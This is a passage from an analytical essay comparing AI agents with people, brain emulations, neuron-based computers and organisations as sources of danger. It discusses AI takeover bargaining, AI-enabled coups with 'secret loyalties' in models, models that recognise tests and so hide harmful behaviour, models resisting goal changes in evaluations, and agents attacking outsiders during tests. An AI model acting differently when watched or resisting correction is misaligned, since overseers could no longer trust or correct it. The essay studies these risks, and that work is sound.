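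Problems arise well before that point. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have a 50% chance of winning, so each would expect 40% from fighting and should accept any peaceful share above that. If the AI grew until its chance of winning was 90%, it would expect 0.9 × 80%, or 72%, from a war, and people could keep the peace only by settling for 28% or less. If the AI were almost sure to win and the war would destroy only 5%, people would be left with about 5%, a peaceful bargain that looks much like a takeover.

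Salib and Goldstein would take away an AI's rights if it used its wealth to increase its ability to harm people. This might work as long as people could see what the AI was buying and were strong enough to enforce the rule. So the proposal seems most useful with AI that is powerful enough to be worth bargaining with but couldn't yet win a war.

The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs Be People Too?* objects that legal personhood would give companies a liability shield. A firm could set up an AI as a separate legal person, have it take risks the firm would not take in its own name, and let it fail when things went wrong. Companies can already use subsidiaries this way. If the AI had \$10,000 and lost \$5 million of a customer's money, the customer could recover almost nothing from it. The law could require such AIs to carry insurance, but the insurer would then have to estimate how likely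 each AI was to misbehave.

If each of a thousand copies of a program had its own bank account, a copy that expected to stop running that evening would have little reason to protect its savings. The July agents that had nearly exhausted their budgets were likewise more willing to take risks. If the copies shared one account, a fine would give each copy a reason to stop the others, though it may seem unfair to those that had done nothing wrong.

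### Death and distance

Fear of death restrains many people, though not suicide bombers. Death also removes people whom nothing else could restrain. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that freed over a million prisoners. An AI ruler need not die, and its goals need not change from one generation to the next. Even a human dictator could leave behind AI officials that enforced his wishes for centuries. Death has done much more to shorten tyrannies than to prevent them, so its absence matters most if a takeover succeeds.

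The need to be physically present restrains people less than it once did. A burglar has to enter the building, where someone may catch her, but the GTG-1002 hackers attacked about 30 organisations without going near them. An AI agent would gain little over these hackers by having no body. It also has a location of a sort, because its weights and chips must be somewhere. Police with a warrant could seize a server as they could arrest a person, if they knew which server to seize and the country's government cooperated.

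A body matters for violence. People who attack others in person risk injury, and they have to look at their victims. Amodei worries about swarms of millions or billions of armed drones, locally controlled by AI, that could defeat any army and follow every citizen around. He admits that such swarms don't exist yet, and they would need factories, fuel and repairs, which for now depend on people.

### Soldiers who can refuse

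Amodei notes that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that there are often limits to how inhumane those people are willing to be. They can refuse to help, as an elite KGB unit did when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991. The unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection. Davidson explained why on the 80,000 Hours podcast, where the host, Rob Wiblin, quoted the saying that no person rules alone. Even Vladimir Putin can't collect all the taxes or hold all the army's guns himself. He has to keep enough people on his side, because they could replace him with someone who served their interests better. If AI systems loyal to him did nearly all the useful work in the economy and the army, he would no longer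 have to care what those people thought.

Davidson describes three ways a small group might seize a country. It could take over the existing armed forces, as in an ordinary military coup. It could use new technology to build forces of its own. Or an elected leader could gradually remove the checks on his power, as Davidson says Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela and Viktor Orbán in Hungary. Davidson counts more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the 20th century. Few took place in mature democracies, but he fears that military AI will create new weaknesses there too.

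Davidson is especially worried about the companies that develop AI. Hundreds of people work on a leading model, and if someone tried to make it serve one person's interests, some of them might notice and report it. Once AI can do their jobs, the head of the company could order obedient AI systems to make the change instead. The result could be what Davidson calls "secret loyalties", where a model appears to respect the law but looks for chances to help one person gain power. If developers used that model to build the next one, the loyalty could pass to the new model and to the systems that governments and armies later bought.

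The leader could also use the models to plan. Davidson estimates that a developer might be able to run hundreds of millions of copies. Someone who secretly diverted 1% of the computers would then have the equivalent of a million talented people working out how to seize power. The true number could be far smaller, but even the equivalent of 1,000 people who worked on such a plan without tiring or telling anyone would be new.

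In all these cases the ambition is human, but machines add to the danger because they let the same ambition achieve more. Suppose two generals want power equally badly, but one has to persuade 10,000 soldiers and officials to break the law, while the other has machines that do as he says. The second is far more likely to succeed. An army of perfectly obedient people would be just as useful to him, but nobody knows how to raise one, whereas companies are trying hard to build AI that does what its users ask. Wiblin and Davidson assume for their discussion that the companies have largely succeeded. Better control over AI would then reduce the risk from the AI's own goals but increase the risk from its owner's goals.

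The protection that AI might remove has often failed. In each of those 200 coups, enough soldiers went along, and Hitler and Stalin always found enough executioners. AI might also do better than soldiers. If a developer trained its models to refuse any order to overthrow a government, and the training worked, every copy would refuse, whereas a general refused by one colonel can look for another. But this depends on who controls the training, and outsiders would need some way to check what the head of the company had asked for.

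A ruler could replace censors, informers and tax clerks with software well before he could replace riot police. Until robots could do that work, he would still need some people on the streets, and they could refuse his orders.

A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* adds that a person who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, since he couldn't easily use people to control it. A misaligned system could then take the power for itself. If the commenter is right, we can't treat human and AI takeover as alternatives, because an attempt at one would make the other more likely. The commenter also argues that if AI systems conquered a country and handed it to the person who had asked for it, that would at least be evidence that developers can get AI to follow instructions.

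### What we can do to software but not to people

Software has so far looked harder to restrain than people, but some restraints work only on software, and one of the best-known arguments for optimism is based on them. *AI is easy to control*, a 2023 essay by the researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, argues that neural networks are much easier to control than people. A developer can read and change every weight in a network, run any number of experiments on it, and train it directly on how to behave, while an employer can't even see inside an employee's brain. Belrose and Pope put the risk of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%.

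Suppose the company suspects that its administrator might steal if nobody were watching. It can check her references and perhaps leave money out to test her, but she will remember the test. With the agent, the company could test a thousand copies on slightly different versions of the same temptation, and none would know about the others. If some of them stole, the developer could retrain the model and test it again, or go back to the previous version if retraining made things worse. Nobody could copy, retrain or restore the administrator this way, and it would be deeply wrong to try.

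These advantages count against the view that software is simply more dangerous than people, but they have limits. Restoring an earlier version undoes a change in the agent, but it won't bring back stolen records, and it won't help if the earlier version already had the fault. Developers can train away only the faults they find.

Belrose and Pope made their case before most of the evidence about how models behave under pressure was available, and before agents from several companies attacked outsiders during tests. Developers had full access to those models' weights too. That access makes control possible, but someone still has to know what to look for and when.

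### Looking inside

Researchers have become better at finding out what the weights do. Interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, resembles neuroscience with much better access to the brain. According to Amodei, Anthropic's researchers can now identify tens of millions of "features" in Claude, which are patterns of activity that correspond to ideas a person would recognise. They can switch some of them on and see how Claude's behaviour changes. In simple cases they can trace the steps Claude takes to reach an answer, such as when it names the capital of the state that contains Dallas.

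Anthropic also uses these methods to check new models for signs of deception or power-seeking before release. Amodei compares this to opening a watch. A watch that keeps perfect time today may have a worn part that will fail next month, and only someone who looks inside will find it.

Nobody knows what every part of a large network does, and a list of tens of millions of features may still leave out the one that matters. Finding a pattern linked to deception is useful evidence that a model may be deceiving someone, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it isn't. Amodei wants developers to combine interpretability with careful training and with monitoring of models in use, so that one method may catch what another misses.

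### Models that recognise tests

Testing many copies helps only if they behave in the test as they would elsewhere. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's pre-release tests. Models vary greatly in how often they do this, and in the sabotage scenario Gemini mentioned that it might be in a test far more often than most of the others. Counts of such mentions may be too low, since a model could recognise a test without saying so. They could also overstate the effect on behaviour, because a model may suspect a test and still act as it would have anyway.

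A simple calculation shows why recognition matters. Suppose a model does something harmful with probability $b$ when it takes the situation to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a fraction $s$ of the tests, the harmful behaviour will appear in a fraction

$$b(1-s)$$

of them. If $b$ is 5% and $s$ is 60%, a thousand tests will reveal about 20 cases where there should have been 50. The developer would underestimate the problem but would still find it. If $s$ is 99.9%, the developer will probably see none. Running more copies of the same tests reduces the effect of chance but can't correct this error.

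The administrator also behaves better at an interview than in daily work. Employers know roughly how much better from long experience with people, but nobody has that experience with a new model.

Inspection can help here. Anthropic's researchers altered a model internally so that it believed nobody was testing it. This exposed, before anyone was hurt, bad behaviour that ordinary tests had understated. No employer could make a job applicant sincerely forget that she was at an interview. It is an open question how well the method works on other models, or on one that recognises tests in a way the researchers haven't found.

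### Retraining and switching off

Retraining and shutdown work best on an agent that has no reason to avoid them. Bostrom argued that an agent with a strong goal does have a reason, and Salib and Goldstein cite evaluations in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals. These were experiments, and the models didn't escape anyone's control, but the results suggest that the threat of correction could lead an agent to hide the fault its developers want to correct.

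Retraining conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI rights. If a company could retrain an AI whenever it liked, it could make the AI sign over its savings, so the right to own property would give the AI little protection. If the law limited retraining to prevent this, people would lose one of their best restraints on AI. Both supporters and critics of the proposal need to say how much retraining they would allow.

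Switching an agent off is simpler, if somebody is able to do it. OpenAI could stop the research model behind the attack on Hugging Face because it still held the weights. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, and the developer can't delete the copies on other people's computers. It can publish a safer version but can't make people use it, and those who want the old one for harmful purposes have the least reason to switch. Publishing does let independent researchers inspect the weights, and it means no single company controls them, which might make one of Davidson's coups harder. But a mistake in a published model is permanent, whereas an employer who hires the wrong administrator has only one person to dismiss.

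Even a developer that holds the only copy of an agent and can switch it off may hesitate to do so. Dennett writes that "options become obligatory" because people adopt new tools for convenience and then lose the ability to do without them, as our primate ancestors lost the ability to make vitamin C once fruit supplied it. If a company's agent handles all its payments, and the staff who used to do this have left, switching the agent off will stop the company from paying anyone. The choice would be much harder if the agent ran a hospital or a power grid.

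### Whether the law looks at the material

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems. It defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions. This definition covers the company's agent but not the administrator, even if she makes the same decisions with the same login.

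The EU's AI Act doesn't mention silicon, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the Act's definition of an AI system even include biological systems if they provide computing capacity. The Act therefore separates machines from people, whatever the machines are made of. That distinction is sensible because criminal and employment law already cover people.

For the most powerful models the Act comes closer to regulating capability. It presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities that could pose a "systemic risk" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A data centre with 100,000 B200 chips, which can perform $2 \times 10^{20}$ operations a second, would pass this mark in

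$$\frac{10^{25}}{2 \times 10^{20}} = 50{,}000\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 14 hours at full capacity.

The amount of computing is easy to measure before anyone knows what a model can do, but it is only a rough guide to danger. The administrator is equally dangerous whether her brain does the equivalent of $10^{14}$ operations a second, the figure Karnofsky assumed for a human-level AI, or $10^{18}$. Yet by her thirtieth birthday it would have done about $10^{23}$ operations at the lower rate, a hundredth of the threshold, and about $10^{27}$ at the higher rate, a hundred times the threshold. Better algorithms can also let a developer reach the same ability with less computing. The Act partly allows for these problems by letting a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and by letting the Commission add a smaller model to the list because of its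 abilities or reach.

The EU's AI Act places duties on the companies that supply or use AI, not on the AI itself. This fits Dennett's view that the law should treat AI systems as tools and license the people who operate them, as it licenses pharmacists and crane operators. Salib and Goldstein think rules that hold only people accountable will fail once AI can act without human oversight. For now there is usually a company to hold responsible. A company that supplies a general-purpose model and breaks the Act's rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

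## Minds that separate the material from its usual properties

The company's administrator and its AI agent differ in material, speed, how easily they can be copied and where their goals come from. If the agent proved more dangerous, the company couldn't tell from this comparison which difference was responsible. It could learn more from minds that combine these properties differently, some of which already exist.

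### Digital minds with human goals

If the company could scan the administrator's brain and run it as software, the resulting brain emulation would have her skills, her conscience, and any grudge she bore about a missed promotion. Like the agent, it could run in many copies. If AI is dangerous mainly because training gives it strange goals, the emulation should be much safer than the agent.

Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that emulations could be dangerous even though each began as a person. An employer could save an emulation when it was rested and interested in its work, start a copy from that moment for every short task, and delete each copy before it got tired. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times. Most people would refuse such a life, but the employer would need only one skilled volunteer who accepted it. He suggests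 that a soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her life's projects.

The employer could select for loyalty in the same way. It could put copies through staged temptations, inspect their software and keep a version that passed every test. Copies might change their minds as they gained experience, but the employer could prevent this by replacing each one after a short time. A ruler could then staff an army and a police force with billions of copies of one loyal person, and assign a copy to watch every other resident.

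Shulman also imagines a war between two powers, one populated by ordinary people and the other by such copies. Either could destroy the other in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Each ordinary citizen of an attacking power would therefore face a 90% chance of death. The copies would lose the same share of their population, but the survivors could replace the dead as fast as they could build computers. Shulman cites economic models in which an economy of emulations doubles every few weeks. If the copies' population doubled every three weeks, it would recover after about 3.3 doublings, or ten weeks. A threat that deters people might therefore not deter the copies, even though the copies' goals came from a person.

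The same loyalty could make the world safer. Two rival states could enforce a ban on dangerous weapons by sending out joint teams of inspectors, with copies loyal to each side, and then resetting the inspectors to an earlier version so that they took no secrets home. Shulman thinks emulations would make it easier for a single power, perhaps one with bad values, to take over the world, but would also help people avoid a ruthless competition that nobody could stop.

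Robin Hanson doubts that shared values would reach so far. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he observes that teams and firms often achieve a lot of loyalty but nations achieve much less. Copies that did different jobs would learn different things, and an employer might be unable to merge this learning into one mind. If it kept resetting them all to the same version, it would lose much of what they had learned. Hanson also thinks contracts could achieve most of what Shulman wants from self-sacrifice, because an emulation could agree before copying itself when each copy's life would end. He accepts that copies of one well-trained worker would cooperate a bit more easily than strangers, but sees no reason for this to lead to a single worldwide organisation.

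These are good objections to a world-spanning superorganism, but they are weaker against a smaller one that could still be dangerous. A general who wanted to seize a country might need a few thousand loyal copies for only a few days. Their values would have little time to drift, and they would hardly need to learn anything new.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that the danger probably depends on the order in which technologies arrive. They think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also think much depends on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time, but it could destabilise world politics if thieves can easily steal that time. They tentatively favour open research, assuming that computers running emulations can be kept secure.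 That assumption looks weaker now that AI agents have broken into Hugging Face.

### How close anyone is to an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulations from simulations. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain, while an emulation produces them for the same internal reasons. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would recall the real memory or report that it had none. The distinction also matters for goals, because a model trained only on the diary might not share the diarist's scruples in a situation she had never written about.

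Nobody has yet faithfully emulated even a worm with 302 neurons, although researchers have had its wiring diagram for nearly four decades, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo on the forum LessWrong. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems claimed that it had put an emulated fruit fly brain, with over 125,000 neurons, into a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that the brain model came from a paper published in 2024 and that Eon had not released the new part, which connects the brain to the body.

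In September, people posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate did not cover the whole path from sensation to movement. One maker, whose fly hits blocks in time to music, admitted that the demonstration worked on a single track. Such demonstrations are difficult partly because a wiring diagram records how many connections join two neurons, but not how strong each connection is or how long its signals take.

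Larger brains also cost a great deal to map. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse brain, with its 70 million neurons, would cost \$200 million to \$300 million, and that paying people to correct tracing errors would add \$7 billion to \$21 billion. AI has made the tracing much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at about \$16,500 per neuron for the original worm map and roughly \$100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at \$100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost \$8.6 trillion. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that a human emulation is probably a few decades away.

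A finished emulation might still be hard to run in large numbers. The LessWrong memo, whose author used Claude for many of the calculations, estimates that an emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips to keep pace with a person, mainly because it would have to hold the state of trillions of connections in memory. If each emulation needed 20,000 chips, a data centre with 100,000 could run five. The first emulations would then be digital but neither fast nor numerous. They also might not learn, because most current brain models keep the strengths of their connections fixed. The memo's author expects such an emulation to behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes.

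Research on brain emulation could also be dangerous before it succeeds. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the argument that any project able to emulate a human brain would have reached dangerous AI capabilities some time earlier. If so, the emulation's human goals would offer little protection, because an AI built from the same discoveries might not share them.

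### Living cells trained for a task

An emulation would put a human character into a computer, while the DishBrain experiment used living brain cells with no human character. Brett Kagan and colleagues, who reported the experiment in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022), grew the cells on a chip covered with electrodes and connected them to a simple version of Pong, a video game in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball.

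Each chip held about a million cells derived from rodent embryos or human stem cells. According to *Playing Brains*, the team chose a sensory area of the chip to receive information and a motor area to control the paddle. Pulses in the sensory area showed where the ball was, and the computer moved the paddle according to activity in the motor area. The cells received predictable pulses when the paddle hit the ball and random pulses when it missed. The design drew on a theory that neurons adjust their activity to make their inputs more predictable.

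Kagan and colleagues report apparent learning within five minutes of play, but not in the control conditions. Further experiments suggested that the cells needed structured feedback on the results of their activity to learn.

The word "sentience" in the title annoyed many neuroscientists. Thirty researchers signed *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) to explain the "widespread negative reaction from the scientific community". An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) welcomed the experiment but described what the cells did as simple circuit responses. Even "playing Pong" is a generous description, because the cells received pulses and fired, and a computer drew the result as a ball and a paddle, though it could have drawn some other game.

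The source of the cells' goal matters more for judging danger. The human cells had none of their donors' ambitions or scruples, so being made of human tissue doesn't guarantee human goals. The team gave the cells a goal by deciding which events would produce predictable pulses. If the theory is right, swapping the signals for hits and misses should have taught the same cells to avoid the ball.

Cortical Labs, the company behind DishBrain, now sells a computer called the CL1 that contains living human neurons, and rents access to other units over the internet. Jacobs's *This \$35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* reports that the company shipped its first 115 units in 2025, and that the cells live for up to six months in good conditions. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) reports that each unit holds about 200,000 neurons, and that 20 units have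 been running in Singapore since August and 120 in Melbourne.

In November the company linked 15 units into a system called HIVE, in which separate groups of neurons work on different parts of a problem. Edwards (2026) writes in *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers* that early experiments suggest it could beat conventional AI at certain tasks. This is a claim about the company's own product, and 15 units contain only about 3 million neurons. The advertised energy savings are also uncertain, since Nexithon Technologies found no published benchmark for them. Jacobs reports that a 30-unit rack uses 850 to 1,000 watts, or about 30 watts per unit. A human brain uses about 20 watts and has more than 400,000 times as many neurons as one unit.

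These computers can still do very little. *Bilim insanları peşine düştü... İnsanların yerini yapay zeka alacak! Beyin hücreleri*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit, reports that researchers at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln have trained a CL1 to play the racing game Mario Kart. Training the neurons for the whole task could take days, but a method called reservoir computing cut this to minutes. The neurons turn incoming signals into complicated patterns, and the researchers train only an outer layer that interprets the patterns. That layer is usually ordinary software, so anyone could copy it, but the copy would probably be of little use with another dish of neurons because their patterns would be different.

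### Silicon that can't be copied exactly

When the neurons in a CL1 die, whatever they have learned is lost. Hinton argues that a machine with no living parts could also lose what it has learned when its hardware fails, and calls this "mortal computation".

An ordinary digital chip treats each voltage as a 0 or a 1 and ignores small deviations. Any working chip of the right kind therefore gives the same answers from the same weights, and a model can outlive the hardware it runs on. The price is high energy use and very precise manufacturing. An analogue chip could save energy by letting physics do the arithmetic. Suppose each input to an artificial neuron is a voltage $V_i$, and each weight is a conductance $G_i$, which measures how easily current flows through a component. The currents add up in a shared wire to give

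$$I = \sum_i G_i V_i,$$

which is the weighted sum that a neural network needs.

But no two analogue chips are exactly alike. A component set to 0.50 might behave like 0.47 on one chip and 0.55 on another. A suitable learning method could adjust each chip until it worked well, without anyone measuring its quirks, but the resulting settings would suit only that chip. A newer chip could learn to imitate the older one's outputs, but that would be slow.

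This remains mostly a proposal. Hinton notes that backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to change each weight in a digital network, scales much better than any method yet found for analogue hardware. Copying might also be easier than he suggests. *Hinton* (2023), a LessWrong post by a writer called the gears to ascension, argues that someone could scan an analogue chip, build an approximate copy and then train the copy to imitate the original. The copy would be inexact, but it might be good enough for a thief who wanted a second AI that can hack.

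A mortal machine would lack several advantages of present AI. Its owner couldn't run identical copies of it, and such machines couldn't pool their learning by averaging weights. Its owner would also lose some means of control, since nobody could test the same version of the mind in many situations or restore an earlier one. An engineer could build both the mortal machine and the copyable one from silicon, so these differences don't depend on the material.

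### People with greater ability

Enhanced people would still have human brains, but more capable ones, perhaps through genetic changes or implants. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, and they think making people more intelligent is a promising use of the time this would gain. They hope much smarter researchers could work out how to give an AI the goals its makers intend, which they think today's researchers are not close to doing.

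They prefer this route to building smarter machines partly because of where the goals come from. An enhanced child would presumably be as ready to learn kindness as any other child, but they think an AI would not be. Enhanced people would also be slow to produce and impossible to copy. Sotala notes that people need two or three decades after birth before they can do productive work, so a method that began with embryos would leave years to notice problems.

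Human goals don't guarantee good conduct. An embezzler who became much smarter could steal more, and an enhanced politician might be better at staging a coup.

Another objection comes from a commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, who expects enhanced people to be better both at making AI safe and at making it powerful, leaving the world in much the same position as before. This objection would be weaker if governments really had stopped the development of superintelligence, because enhanced researchers would have less opportunity to speed it up. But the commenter thinks a permanent halt would require shutting down related basic research everywhere on Earth, which he considers extremely unlikely.

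### Organisations that exceed any one person

A company of people of ordinary ability can already design an aircraft that no single employee fully understands. For this reason, Bach expected AGI only to add to the power of organisations. Sotala replied that organisations can't speed up or redesign their members' minds.

Sotala also describes a weakness in organisations' goals. A small interest group inside an organisation can take it over, as when the managers of a pension fund run it for their bonuses rather than for the pensioners. Procedures such as peer review can correct some individual mistakes, but working in a group introduces others, such as a tendency to agree with colleagues. An organisation can therefore do things that hardly any of its members want. A firm might sell a dangerous medicine because it pays each of its staff to meet a sales target, even though none of them wishes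 to harm anyone. Training can similarly give an AI a goal that its developers didn't intend.

Bach's claim is most convincing while people still do most of the work. If a company replaced its whole staff with copies of one model, it would escape the limits that Sotala describes. It could speed up every department, change every worker's habits overnight, and open an exact duplicate of itself in another city. Today a fast-food chain can copy its recipes and manuals, but each new branch has to find and train its own staff. So AGI could change what kind of agent an organisation is, as well as how powerful it is.

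### Comparing the cases

The table compares these minds with ordinary people and current AI models. The entries for hypothetical minds are predictions, and the ones about speed are the least certain.

| Kind of mind | Material | Exact copies possible? | Faster than a person? | Where its goals come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | Living cells | No | No | Evolution and upbringing |
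| Enhanced people (hypothetical) | Living cells, perhaps with implants | No | Perhaps somewhat | Evolution and upbringing |
| Organisations | People and their tools | No | No, but they can do more at once | Founders, members and incentives |
| Living-neuron computers | Living cells on a chip | No | No evidence of it | Training for a task |
| Mortal AI (hypothetical) | Analogue silicon | No, only approximate ones | Unknown | Training |
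| Brain emulations (hypothetical) | Digital silicon | Yes | Probably not at first | A particular person, then selection among copies |
| Present AI models | Digital silicon | Yes | At some tasks | Human writing and further training |

Exact copying depends on a mind being digital, not on its being made of silicon. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call it one of the most basic features of software, provided that hardware is available. Mortal AI would run on silicon but could not be copied exactly. Exact copying is also possible without silicon, since the first electronic computers were digital and used glass valves. A big enough machine of that kind could run a copy of the company's agent, though extremely slowly.

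A mind's material also doesn't determine where its goals come from. The administrator and DishBrain both use living cells, but the administrator has human goals, while DishBrain had a goal set by a laboratory. A digital mind could get its goals from training or from the person it was copied from. Whether a mind can be copied exactly doesn't determine the origin of its goals either, since an emulation could be copied exactly and would have human goals.

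Among the minds in the table that exist today, only AI models combine exact copying with goals that come from training. If they cause more harm than people do, their record alone won't show how much each property contributed. Living-neuron computers have trained goals without exact copying, but they are far too weak to compare usefully. A human emulation would be a better comparison because it could be copied like the agent but would start with the administrator's goals.
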